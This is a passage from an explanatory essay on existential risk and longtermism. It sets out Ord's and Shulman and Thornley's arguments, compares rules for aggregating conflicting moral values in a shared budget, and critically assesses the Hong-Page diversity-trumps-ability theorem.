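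Some longtermists are uneasy with the argument from enormous numbers of future people. In the interview, Ord said that he had always found it "a bit like a trick", and that people in the humanities can find it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions that way. He therefore gives several reasons for preventing existential catastrophe, any one of which would be enough:

- The present: a catastrophe would almost certainly be terrible for everyone alive at the time.
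- The future: humanity could last for millions of years or far longer, with much better lives than ours.
- The past: about 10,000 generations have built up and handed on what we have, and we would be the first to fail to do so. Ord takes this idea of a partnership between generations from the eighteenth-century writer Edmund Burke.
- Character: if we think of humanity as a single person, it is reckless. Ord compares governments that plan at most two elections ahead to a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours.
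- Our place in the universe: Earth may be the only place with intelligent life.

Most of these reasons support preventing extinction without implying that stagnation would be a catastrophe. A society that kept its libraries, farms and hospitals running for a billion years would hand on its inheritance 40 million times, at 25 years to a generation. It could be patient and prudent, and the universe would still contain intelligent life. Only the argument from the future clearly counts against it, and then only if the lost possibilities are much better than what remains. (Someone might say that we owe it to past generations to keep improving what they gave us, but this is a further step.)

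Ord also gives a reason to prevent human extinction that might appeal to someone who cares most about the natural world. Only humans can decide to protect other species from a natural disaster. In about a billion years the sun will make Earth uninhabitable for almost all of them, and only humanity or its successors could block some of the sunlight and delay this, perhaps by several billion years. A steward who would prefer human extinction to space settlement might still want people to survive as caretakers.

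Some philosophers think extinction would be wrong, but not because billions of people would never be born. Cremer and Kemp cite one of them, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that it would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause. She is a contractualist. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and people who never exist can't reject anything.

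This account covers every realistic disaster, since pandemics and nuclear wars cause great suffering. It might not cover a case Ord mentions, in which everyone lives out a natural life and humanity then painlessly disappears. A contractualist could object just as strongly to a disaster that killed nearly everyone as to one that killed everyone, and so might see little reason to treat extinction as a special priority.

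Others value the survival of humanity in itself. According to Cremer and Kemp, this can be a reason to want the species to last but not to want it to be as large as possible. Greaves also points to work by the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Stefan Riedener on why extinction might be enormously bad for reasons other than lost welfare. Riedener approaches the question from Thomism, the Christian tradition that follows Thomas Aquinas. A believer who accepted a religious argument against extinction could support the same pandemic programme as a total utilitarian without adding up any lives.

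Some people doubt that extinction would be a special kind of loss. A review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books calls Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. It cites his admission that when he was younger he sometimes took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might not be bad. For people who still hold that view, the only reason to act is the interests of people alive today, though that may be sufficient.

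### What cost-benefit analysis already justifies

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. Both worked in the existential-risk field when they wrote the chapter, Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

Their method is the one American agencies use for road safety and pollution. Economists estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, for instance by seeing how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life. The benefit of a safety measure is then

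people protected × value of a statistical life × reduction in each person's risk of death

Shulman and Thornley apply this formula to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, research on AI safety, and a network to monitor water and sewage for new germs. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much stricter threshold than the usual 10% of the population. They estimate that the package would lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

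With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in the catastrophe. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. For 330 million Americans and the lowest official value of a life, this gives

330,000,000 × $7,000,000 × 0.00055 = $1.27 trillion

Government analysts also discount future benefits. If all the benefit came at the end of the decade, the highest standard rate of 7% a year would reduce it to $646 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it would still pass a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

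| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 0.1 points, life worth $7 million, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, but counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, life worth $11.8 million, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

Shulman and Thornley regard the last row as more realistic. None of the rows gives any value to the lives of people outside the United States.

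The estimated reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. On the cautious assumptions in the first row, the package is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They don't derive it from evidence about particular measures.

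Whether that seems modest depends on how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The package would need to remove only about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk. But if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would have to remove more than half of the risk. A sceptic could therefore share all of Shulman and Thornley's values and still reject their conclusion.

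The case for pandemic measures doesn't rely on these estimates. Those measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, a risk of about 1% a year, so the measures would have to reduce that risk by only a fifth to justify their cost.

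Cost-benefit analysis also contains value judgements. The value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford to pay, so the analysis would justify much less protection in a poor country, even though its people have just as much to lose. It also treats a death in ten years as less important than a death today. But American agencies already make these judgements when they regulate cars and power stations, and a government that accepts them there can apply them to pandemics without a new moral theory.

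### Why governments should not adopt strong longtermism

If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that believed this might do. It could build self-sustaining colonies deep underground, with residents permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from research that carried even a tiny risk. To afford all this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks.

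They think no democratic government could adopt such a policy and stay in power, and that imposing one on unwilling citizens would be morally objectionable. Most people want extinction prevented, but the surveys provide little evidence that they would make sacrifices on this scale.

A longtermist can answer that this is a caricature. People can weigh everyone's interests equally, no matter when they live, and still believe in limits on what a government may demand of its citizens. Someone moved by Burke's idea of a partnership between generations might want to do more than cost-benefit analysis recommends without wanting to abolish pensions. Both points seem right, but a finance ministry can't use either to work out how much risk reduction to expect for each billion dollars, whereas cost-benefit analysis at least gives an answer.

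More surprisingly, Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. They think most of the best measures against extinction are also cheap ways to save people now alive, so an ordinary cost-benefit policy would fund them anyway. Further measures would achieve less because each one leaves less risk for the next to remove.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halved the first chance would remove half a percentage point, as would a monitoring network that halved the second. But once the network exists, safer research would remove only a quarter of a point.

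How well this holds in practice depends on which measures come first. It is most convincing when governments have barely begun to act. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year, but that figure is now out of date, since private donors alone gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025. The cheap measures against AI risk may not work, and perhaps only something costly, such as a long halt to AI development, would.

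Refuges are the main exception to this agreement between the two policies. A bunker in which a few thousand people could survive and later rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would let governments build refuges if citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. At $5 per American, this would come to $1.65 billion a year. As precedent, they cite the US Department of Justice, which counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

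On this view, longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more, but should not press governments to go beyond what those citizens are willing to pay for. Shulman and Thornley think this should apply in private lobbying as well as in public, partly out of respect for other people's preferences.

### Where agreement runs out

People who agree on preventing extinction can still disagree about how much to give up for it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) takes a longtermist view but disputes Bostrom's rule that people who want to do good impartially should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one of its cases, small terrorist groups can make weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5%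 less valuable for as long as it lasted.

If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Anyone who accepts these figures should prefer the 1% risk of extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive might choose differently, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while most of the loss under the world government would affect later generations.

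People with the same values also disagree about halting technologies, because they disagree about what is feasible. Ord said in 2020 that he did not recommend trying to slow technological progress. He argued that if one country held back, others would run ahead, and that by calling for a slowdown, the few people who cared about the long-term future would only annoy those they needed to persuade. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists international agreements to delay artificial general intelligence as one way to improve the long-term future, because they would give humanity more time to deliberate.

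Even if a halt were feasible, people would weigh its harms differently. Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation could deprive people now alive of cures. A ten-year delay would matter more to a patient who needs such a cure than to a total utilitarian, for whom ten years is a tiny part of the future.

Space settlement divides people more sharply. Greaves gives it as a possible example of an existential eucatastrophe, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, while the steward regards it as worse than extinction. They could still agree on a temporary ban on settling space or claiming its resources, which *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests to stop people from dividing up those resources too early. That agreement would end when the ban came up for renewal, because the steward would want it made permanent and the supporter of settlement would want a better form of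 settlement to follow.

The deepest disagreement is about creating more people. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with war ended and nature restored. The paper reports its authors' intuition that no future could be so good that we should give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A total utilitarian who maximizes expected well-being should take the gamble if the better future contains more than a thousand times as much well-being as the utopia.

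## How can conflicting values be combined in one decision?

Some citizens may be willing to risk the common-sense utopia for a chance at a far larger future, while others never would, but their government can pass only one budget. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for combining conflicting values into one decision. These rules can lead to opposite decisions even when everyone agrees on the facts.

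An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. A country divides a budget between long-run survival, which gets a share x, and relief for people in need today, which gets the remaining 1 − x. Ten per cent of its citizens are longtermists who value only survival spending, and they score each budget at 1,000,000x. The other 90% are humanitarians who value only relief, and they score it at 1 − x. (Most real people care about both.)

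| Rule | Share for long-run survival |
|---|---|
| Add everyone's scores as they stand | 100% |
| Rescale both views to run from 0 to 1, then add | 0% |
| Majority vote | 0% |
| Bargain weighted by group size, with nothing for either side if talks fail | 10% |
| Moral parliament | 10% with a deal, 0% without one |

### Doubt and disagreement

Philosophers designed several of these rules for moral uncertainty, where one decision-maker doubts which moral view is right. The budget instead involves moral disagreement, because the longtermists and the humanitarians may each be sure of their own view. The country can still use the same arithmetic, replacing an uncertain person's 10% credence (degree of belief) in longtermism with the 10% of its citizens who are longtermists. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, suggest that groups whose members disagree could use the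 paper's rule in this way.

Someone who is unsure which values are right has reasons to follow a rule for combining them that people who disagree with each other may lack. A person who thinks longtermism has a 10% chance of being right has a reason of their own to spend something on survival, just as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen. A humanitarian who is certain that longtermists are wrong would need some other reason to share the budget with them, such as fairness or keeping the peace.

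Cremer and Kemp argue that because every moral theory has some implications that clash with our intuitions, it matters all the more which choices a wider range of people would prefer. This argument needs an extra premise, either that other people's opinions are evidence about what is right or that people have a right to a say regardless of the evidence.

People also behave differently from theories. They can exaggerate how much they care, and they can refuse to cooperate if they dislike the result.

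### Adding up the scores

The most popular rule for an uncertain person is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is according to a given moral theory. You score every option on each theory you find plausible, multiply each score by your credence in that theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat the rule at book length. With shares of the population in place of credences, a budget's total is

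0.1 × 1,000,000x + 0.9 × (1 − x) = 0.9 + 99,999.1x

This total rises with x, so the whole budget goes to survival. The humanitarians' large majority makes almost no difference. In a country of ten million people, ten longtermists would outweigh everyone else.

Diminishing returns barely increase the share that goes to humanitarian relief. If each extra dollar did less good than the one before, so that the scores were 1,000,000√x and √(1 − x), relief would get about eight cents out of a billion dollars.

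All of this depends on the figure of 1,000,000, which means something only if both sides measure value in the same unit. Greaves and Ord show how much the unit matters by comparing a population of 4 people with a well-being of 50 each to one of 16 people with 25 each. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view, which adds up well-being, and worse by 25 on the average view. Someone with equal credence in both views should therefore prefer the larger population. But multiplying the average view's scores by a million would not change how it ranks populations, and the same person should then prefer the smaller one.

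One solution is to compare theories through a case on which they agree. A total utilitarian and someone who counts only people now alive can agree on the value of curing a living patient, so they can use that value as a shared unit. This doesn't work for theories with too little in common, such as utilitarianism and an absolute ban on eating pork. Some philosophers think such comparisons are meaningless.

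Comparing how strongly different people hold their values can be just as hard. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum imagines one person who thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If both values have infinite strength, adding them gives no answer. Adding raw scores also rewards exaggeration. If the humanitarians claimed to value relief at a billion, the whole budget would go to relief.

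### Why views that value large populations tend to win

Greaves and Ord found something like the budget result in realistic cases. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. The present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being.

The same multiplication as in the bednet calculation gives an average of 700 million lives saved by the measure, out of 70 trillion future lives. The sacrifice gives up as much well-being as seven million lives contain. On the total view, the net gain is 693 million lives, 99 times the loss on a view that counts only people now alive. A person who takes only these two views seriously should favour the sacrifice as long as their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the other. For settling 100,000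 planets, on assumptions that Greaves and Ord call fairly conservative, a ratio of one to 100 million between the two credences is enough.

The stakes on the total view grow without limit as the possible future population grows, while the stakes on the average view, or on views that count only people now alive, stay below some fixed limit. With enough possible future people, the total view therefore determines the decision at any credence above zero.

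A view can avoid being outweighed by the total view only if its opposition also grows with the numbers. Some philosophers hold that a new life improves the world only if it goes better than some "critical level". If future lives were mediocre and someone had enough credence in a high critical level, the same arithmetic would favour preventing those lives. The view of a steward who regards every settled planet as a further loss could also avoid being outweighed. The rule thus favours views on which numbers matter without limit, whether or not those views favour large populations.

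Critics call it fanatical to let a moral view decide a choice because its stakes are huge, even when it is very unlikely to be true. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but learns that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. She multiplies that number by the small probability she gives to their being able to suffer, and concludes that she should devote nearly all her time and money to reducing insect suffering.

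Greaves and Ord reply that their cases are more like home insurance than such extremes. They think an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in total or critical-level views. But they accept that a reader might reasonably reject the rule because of their result.

Their defence is weaker for a divided country. If 1% of citizens are certain of the total view and the other 99% have no credence in it, the rule requires the 99% to make sacrifices for it.

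Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's proof that every approach to uncertainty has one of three faults: it lets tiny chances of enormous gains dominate, is too timid about such gains, or ranks options inconsistently from one choice to the next.

### Equal scales and majority votes

Normalising prevents large numbers from dominating by giving every view the same scale. If the worst budget counts as 0 and the best as 1 on both views, the longtermists' score becomes x, and the total is

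0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x

The combined score falls as survival's share of the budget, x, rises, so relief gets the whole budget. With two opposed groups and linear scores, normalising amounts to majority rule, and the budget would switch to survival once longtermists passed 50%. With diminishing returns (√x and √(1 − x)), survival would get about 1.2% of the budget (1/82).

One weakness of normalising is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose officials add a scheme that would make poverty much worse. Humanitarians score it at −9 and longtermists at 0. The humanitarians' scale now runs from −9 to 1, so moving the whole budget from relief to survival lowers their score by only a tenth of the scale's length. Their weighted loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is smaller than the longtermists' weighted gain of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so adding the scheme changes the best budget from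 all relief to all survival.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which a grant-maker receives an application to inject rats with random chemicals. They suggest setting the scales using only serious contenders, leaving out any option that is worse than another on some view and better on none. That would restore the original answer here. But whoever decides which serious options are considered can still influence the scales.

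A majority vote does not need a scale for measuring how much people value each outcome. Ninety per cent prefer every dollar to go to relief, so x = 0. Because the vote ignores how strongly people feel, the result would be the same if the humanitarians hardly cared and the longtermists cared a great deal.

With three causes, majorities can also contradict each other. Suppose three equal groups rank survival, relief and nature conservation as follows:

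| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Survival | Relief | Nature |
| Group B | Relief | Nature | Survival |
| Group C | Nature | Survival | Relief |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer survival to relief, two-thirds prefer relief to nature, and two-thirds prefer nature to survival. Whichever cause wins, two-thirds of people prefer another to it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

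In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. If there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
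- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Cycles arise only from some combinations of rankings, so the theorem doesn't show that every vote will go wrong. It also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Adding up raw scores avoids the theorem by taking into account how strongly people feel, but then someone has to compare one person's feelings with another's.

### Bargaining over the budget

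Bargaining theory uses strength of feeling without comparing it between people. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, each side measures its gain over what it would get if talks failed, and the best agreement has the highest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a weighted version to moral uncertainty by imagining that moral theories bargain with each other. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory before multiplying.

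For the country, group sizes can serve as the weights. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of logarithms, so if both sides would get zero without an agreement, the country maximises

0.1 ln x + 0.9 ln(1 − x)

The longtermists' factor of a million does not affect the best x, because ln(1,000,000x) is ln x plus a constant. The sum is highest where 0.1/x = 0.9/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.1.

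The result is a compromise because logarithms measure proportional changes. When survival has 1% of the budget, moving another 1% to it doubles the longtermists' share and takes only about a hundredth of the humanitarians' share. As survival's share grows, the same transfer becomes a smaller proportional gain for the longtermists, and at 10% the weighted gains and losses balance.

The fallback has a large effect because each side first gets what its fallback is worth, and the two then divide the rest in a ratio of one to nine. The table gives fallbacks as shares of the budget.

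| If talks fail | Worth to longtermists | Worth to humanitarians | Agreed share for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends anything | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Half the budget goes to relief and the rest stays unspent | 0 | 0.5 | 5% |
| The majority spends everything on relief | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Longtermists control 40% of the money, and each side spends its own | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| A crisis leaves the poor far worse off | 0 | −9 | 100% |

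In the third row, humanitarians can get everything they want without the longtermists' agreement, so they have no reason to concede anything. In the last row, the humanitarians have so much to lose that they give up the whole budget. A ruthless group could gain by threatening to cause such a crisis. Bargaining therefore starts from the power each group already has, and its result is only as fair as what would happen without an agreement.

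For one uncertain person, the fallback is hard to define because there is no real negotiation between theories that could fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result according to each theory and a lottery in which each theory's chance of being followed equals the person's credence in it. They find no obviously correct choice.

Bargaining is most useful when there is a project that both sides like. Suppose, in a case adapted from another of their examples, that a vaccine programme gives each side 70% of the value it would get by spending the same money on its favourite cause. If each side's fallback is worth zero, the weighted bargain puts a third of the budget into vaccines and the rest into relief. The humanitarians still get 90% of the value of their ideal budget, as they did when survival got 10%, while the longtermists get 23% of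 theirs instead of 10%. Adding normalised scores would still give the whole budget to relief.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two objections to their own method. The first is that, when scores change linearly with funding, the method ranks splitting the budget no higher than a lottery with the same average result. For example, giving survival 10% of the budget counts the same as taking a 10% chance of giving it the whole budget. Most people who want to split a budget would presumably dislike that gamble.

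Second, the answer depends on whether people settle issues one at a time or together. In the paper's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to preventing extinction or to helping homeless people. She is torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she treats the choices separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each, with an average score of 0 on both views. If she treats them as a package, the solution is to fund extinction prevention and refuse to kill, which scores 9 out of 10 on both views. The package is clearly better, but nobody can combine every decision they will ever make, and any narrower choice of package is somewhat arbitrary.

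Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the 2024 journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave the question open.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) published an early sketch of a related idea, which he worked out with Ord and offered only as a metaphor. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote.

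Newberry and Ord add a voting procedure in which delegates believe that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, because every vote it wins over lowers the chance of a result it hates. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so a fringe proposal can't succeed by luck.

In the budget example, survival has 10 delegates and relief has 90. Without a deal, they expect a 10% chance of x = 1 and a 90% chance of x = 0. With straight-line scores, only a split that gives survival exactly 10% is as good as this lottery for both sides. Neither side gains from that split, so they may not bother to agree. If they don't, everyone votes for their favourite and relief gets everything. With diminishing returns, both sides would prefer any split that gives survival between 1% and 19%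 to the lottery, so a deal is much more likely.

This procedure doesn't carry over to real parliaments. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates never discover that no lottery takes place, but real politicians would soon notice. A real assembly would have to either hold the lottery and sometimes accept a result that nine in ten members opposed, or let the majority win, which would remove the incentive to compromise.

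Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, software for donors released in 2024, represents worldviews as delegates who divide money among charitable projects. Each worldview combines moral theories and values with an attitude to risk. Users choose how many delegates each worldview gets and which of several procedures the delegates use to decide, so they can see whether a recommendation depends on their values or on the procedure.

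Other philosophers propose dividing the money instead of voting. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes an imaginary negotiation in which each moral theory's representative starts with resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. This favours a mixture of causes, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to favour longtermist ones. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations, so she might split her donations 60 to 40. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) think this response is so widely shared that it might count as common sense, and have developed a bargaining method that supports it.

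Proportional division suits charities that work independently of each other, but it is much harder to apply to a decision about banning a dangerous technology. A ban in a tenth of the world's countries might achieve almost nothing, and few people would accept a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of a permanent worldwide ban. Compromise on such decisions requires changing the options, for example by making a ban temporary or exempting medical research.

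### Whose views, measured how?

Before a country can use any of these rules, someone has to decide what goes into them. Baum, who writes about designing AI systems to follow society's values, divides this task into deciding whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them.

The budget example assumed that every citizen counts equally and nobody else counts. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most countries don't let them vote. Counting foreigners, animals or future generations could change the group sizes completely. Baum adds that if AI systems ever had a claim to be counted, they could outnumber humans by copying themselves.

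How values are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 attempts to measure how much people discount future gains and losses, with results ranging from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that people value the future more than the present, and an infinite rate means that they give the future no value. The results vary partly because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but much of the variation seems to come from how they measured people's preferences. Depending on the method, a survey of the same citizens might find that most of them are longtermists or that hardly any are.

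Some theorists would measure what people would want after ideal reflection. Baum doubts that such reflection always improves on common sense, and gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. If everyone acted on that conclusion, humanity would die out.

Combining people's values in one decision involves choosing whether to add up their well-being before or after accounting for their attitudes to risk. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, compares leaving two people with 5 units of well-being each with tossing a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss always produces a total of 11 instead of 10, so it is the better option if we add up well-being first. But suppose both people are cautious and value a 50% chance of a gain at only a quarter of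 the gain's full value. Each then values the toss at 2.75, and if we add up these values, the toss is worth 5.5, which is less than the 10 from leaving things as they are.

Mogensen argues that only the second method, which starts from each person's own view of the gamble, plausibly respects people's attitudes to risk. But he knows of no acceptable way to extend it to choices that affect how many people will exist, which include every decision about extinction.

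In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views can't replace moral judgement and often hides where someone made that judgement. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the outcome.

A country can't escape these choices by voting on them, because someone must first decide who can vote. Seth Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that the case for relying on society's combined values is weaker than it looks. Still, an official who chooses a voting rule usually leaves more of the decision to other people than one who chooses the budget. But if the official already knows everyone's scores, choosing between the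 rules in the budget example means choosing whether survival gets nothing, a tenth or everything.

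## Would wider public participation produce better decisions?

An official who chooses the rule for combining people's values may determine the result by that choice. Cremer and Kemp would rather have ordinary citizens deliberate and then vote, each with equal power, partly because this is fairer and partly because they expect it to produce better decisions. They argue that inclusive groups judge more accurately than small expert ones, and that citizens would block extreme measures. They rely heavily on a mathematical theorem for the first claim and on how democracies have dealt with famine and war for the second.

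### A theorem about problem-solvers

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers. Their theorem treats a problem as a finite list of solutions, each with a score. A problem-solver is a rule that starts from one solution and either stays there or moves to another. The theorem needs these assumptions:

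- Everyone scores the solutions in the same way, no two solutions tie, and one is best.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing by trying twice.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
- Solvers work in relay, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.
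- There are unlimited copies of each solver.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers n and N, with n smaller than N, such that n solvers drawn at random do better together than the top n performers from a separate random draw of N solvers.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example. Here the solvers are called Ann, Bob and Cara, and the four plans score 25, 50, 75 and 100. The table shows where each person or group ends up.

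| Starting plan | Ann | Bob | Cara | Bob and Cara | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (25) | B | A | B | C | D |
| B (50) | B | C | B | C | D |
| C (75) | D | C | C | C | D |
| D (100) | D | D | D | D | D |
| Average score | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 81.25 | 100 |

Ann is the best individual, but a second Ann would add nothing, because she would get stuck in the same place. Bob and Cara are both worse than Ann, yet together they beat any number of Anns on average, since Cara can get from A to B and Bob from B to C. (Romaniega writes that a group without Ann can't outperform her here. On average it can, though Ann does better from C, where she finds the best plan and the other two don't.)

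### How much do the assumptions prove?

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If no one can always solve a problem alone but the whole group always can, the group will obviously do better than any one member.

Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws produce a group that includes all six solvers more than 99.9% of the time. Choosing the best 50 from 10,000 throws almost certainly produces 50 copies of the same solver, who perform no better than one. The random group does better because it contains all six solvers, including the best one. The theorem depends on having these copies, which an employer choosing among real job applicants would not have.

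Thompson also found that the original version was false because it left out the condition about ties. Romaniega adds that under the same assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the perfect answer. If that seems implausible for a parliament, there is reason to doubt that the assumptions apply to one.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that they show little appreciation of how social scientists use mathematics. The reply has a point, since a theorem can follow easily from its assumptions and still be useful. But this theorem's usefulness then depends on whether real groups resemble the model.

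Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, think the main support for the claim that diverse groups can outperform experts comes from Hong and Page's computer simulation, which they repeated. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver had three different numbers from 1 to 12. It checked the points that many steps ahead, moved when it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its numbers led higher. Working in relay, nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, while the nine best individual solvers reached 92.53. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers tended to have the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

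Thompson attributed this to randomness, because groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original explanation, and a test by Grim and colleagues supports it. Grim and colleagues used a non-random method to pick groups that covered as many of the available numbers as possible, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. Hong and Page's measure had treated the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, though they contain the same numbers.

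Grim and colleagues also found that on a random ring, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers were just lucky. When neighbouring points had similar heights, skill carried over from one ring to another, as we expect of real experts, and groups of top performers usually beat random groups. The margins were small (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting), and random groups did better again when solvers had a wider range of numbers to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

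*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem can't apply to a choice between two options. With only two options, someone must be able to move from the worse to the better. That person then reaches the best option from either starting point, which the theorem rules out. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote on banning a technology.

### Rare catastrophes and contested values

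In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Hélène Landemore (2012) uses Hong and Page's work to defend both deliberation and majority voting. For example, during deliberation in the film *Twelve Angry Men*, one juror's doubts lead the other eleven to re-examine the evidence and acquit. When people then vote, those who look at different signs tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Landemore accepts that voting amplifies mistakes most people share, but thinks the worst cases are unlikely in a free society with minimally informed voters.

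For numerical estimates, the cancelling of mistakes follows an exact formula:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose three people put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 30%, averaging 12%. If the true chance is 10%, the average is closer than any of the three estimates. If the true chance is 1%, the average is 11 points too high, and the group would have done better to use the first person's estimate. The formula holds either way. People can soon learn whose weather forecasts to trust, but rare catastrophes give them almost no results to learn from.

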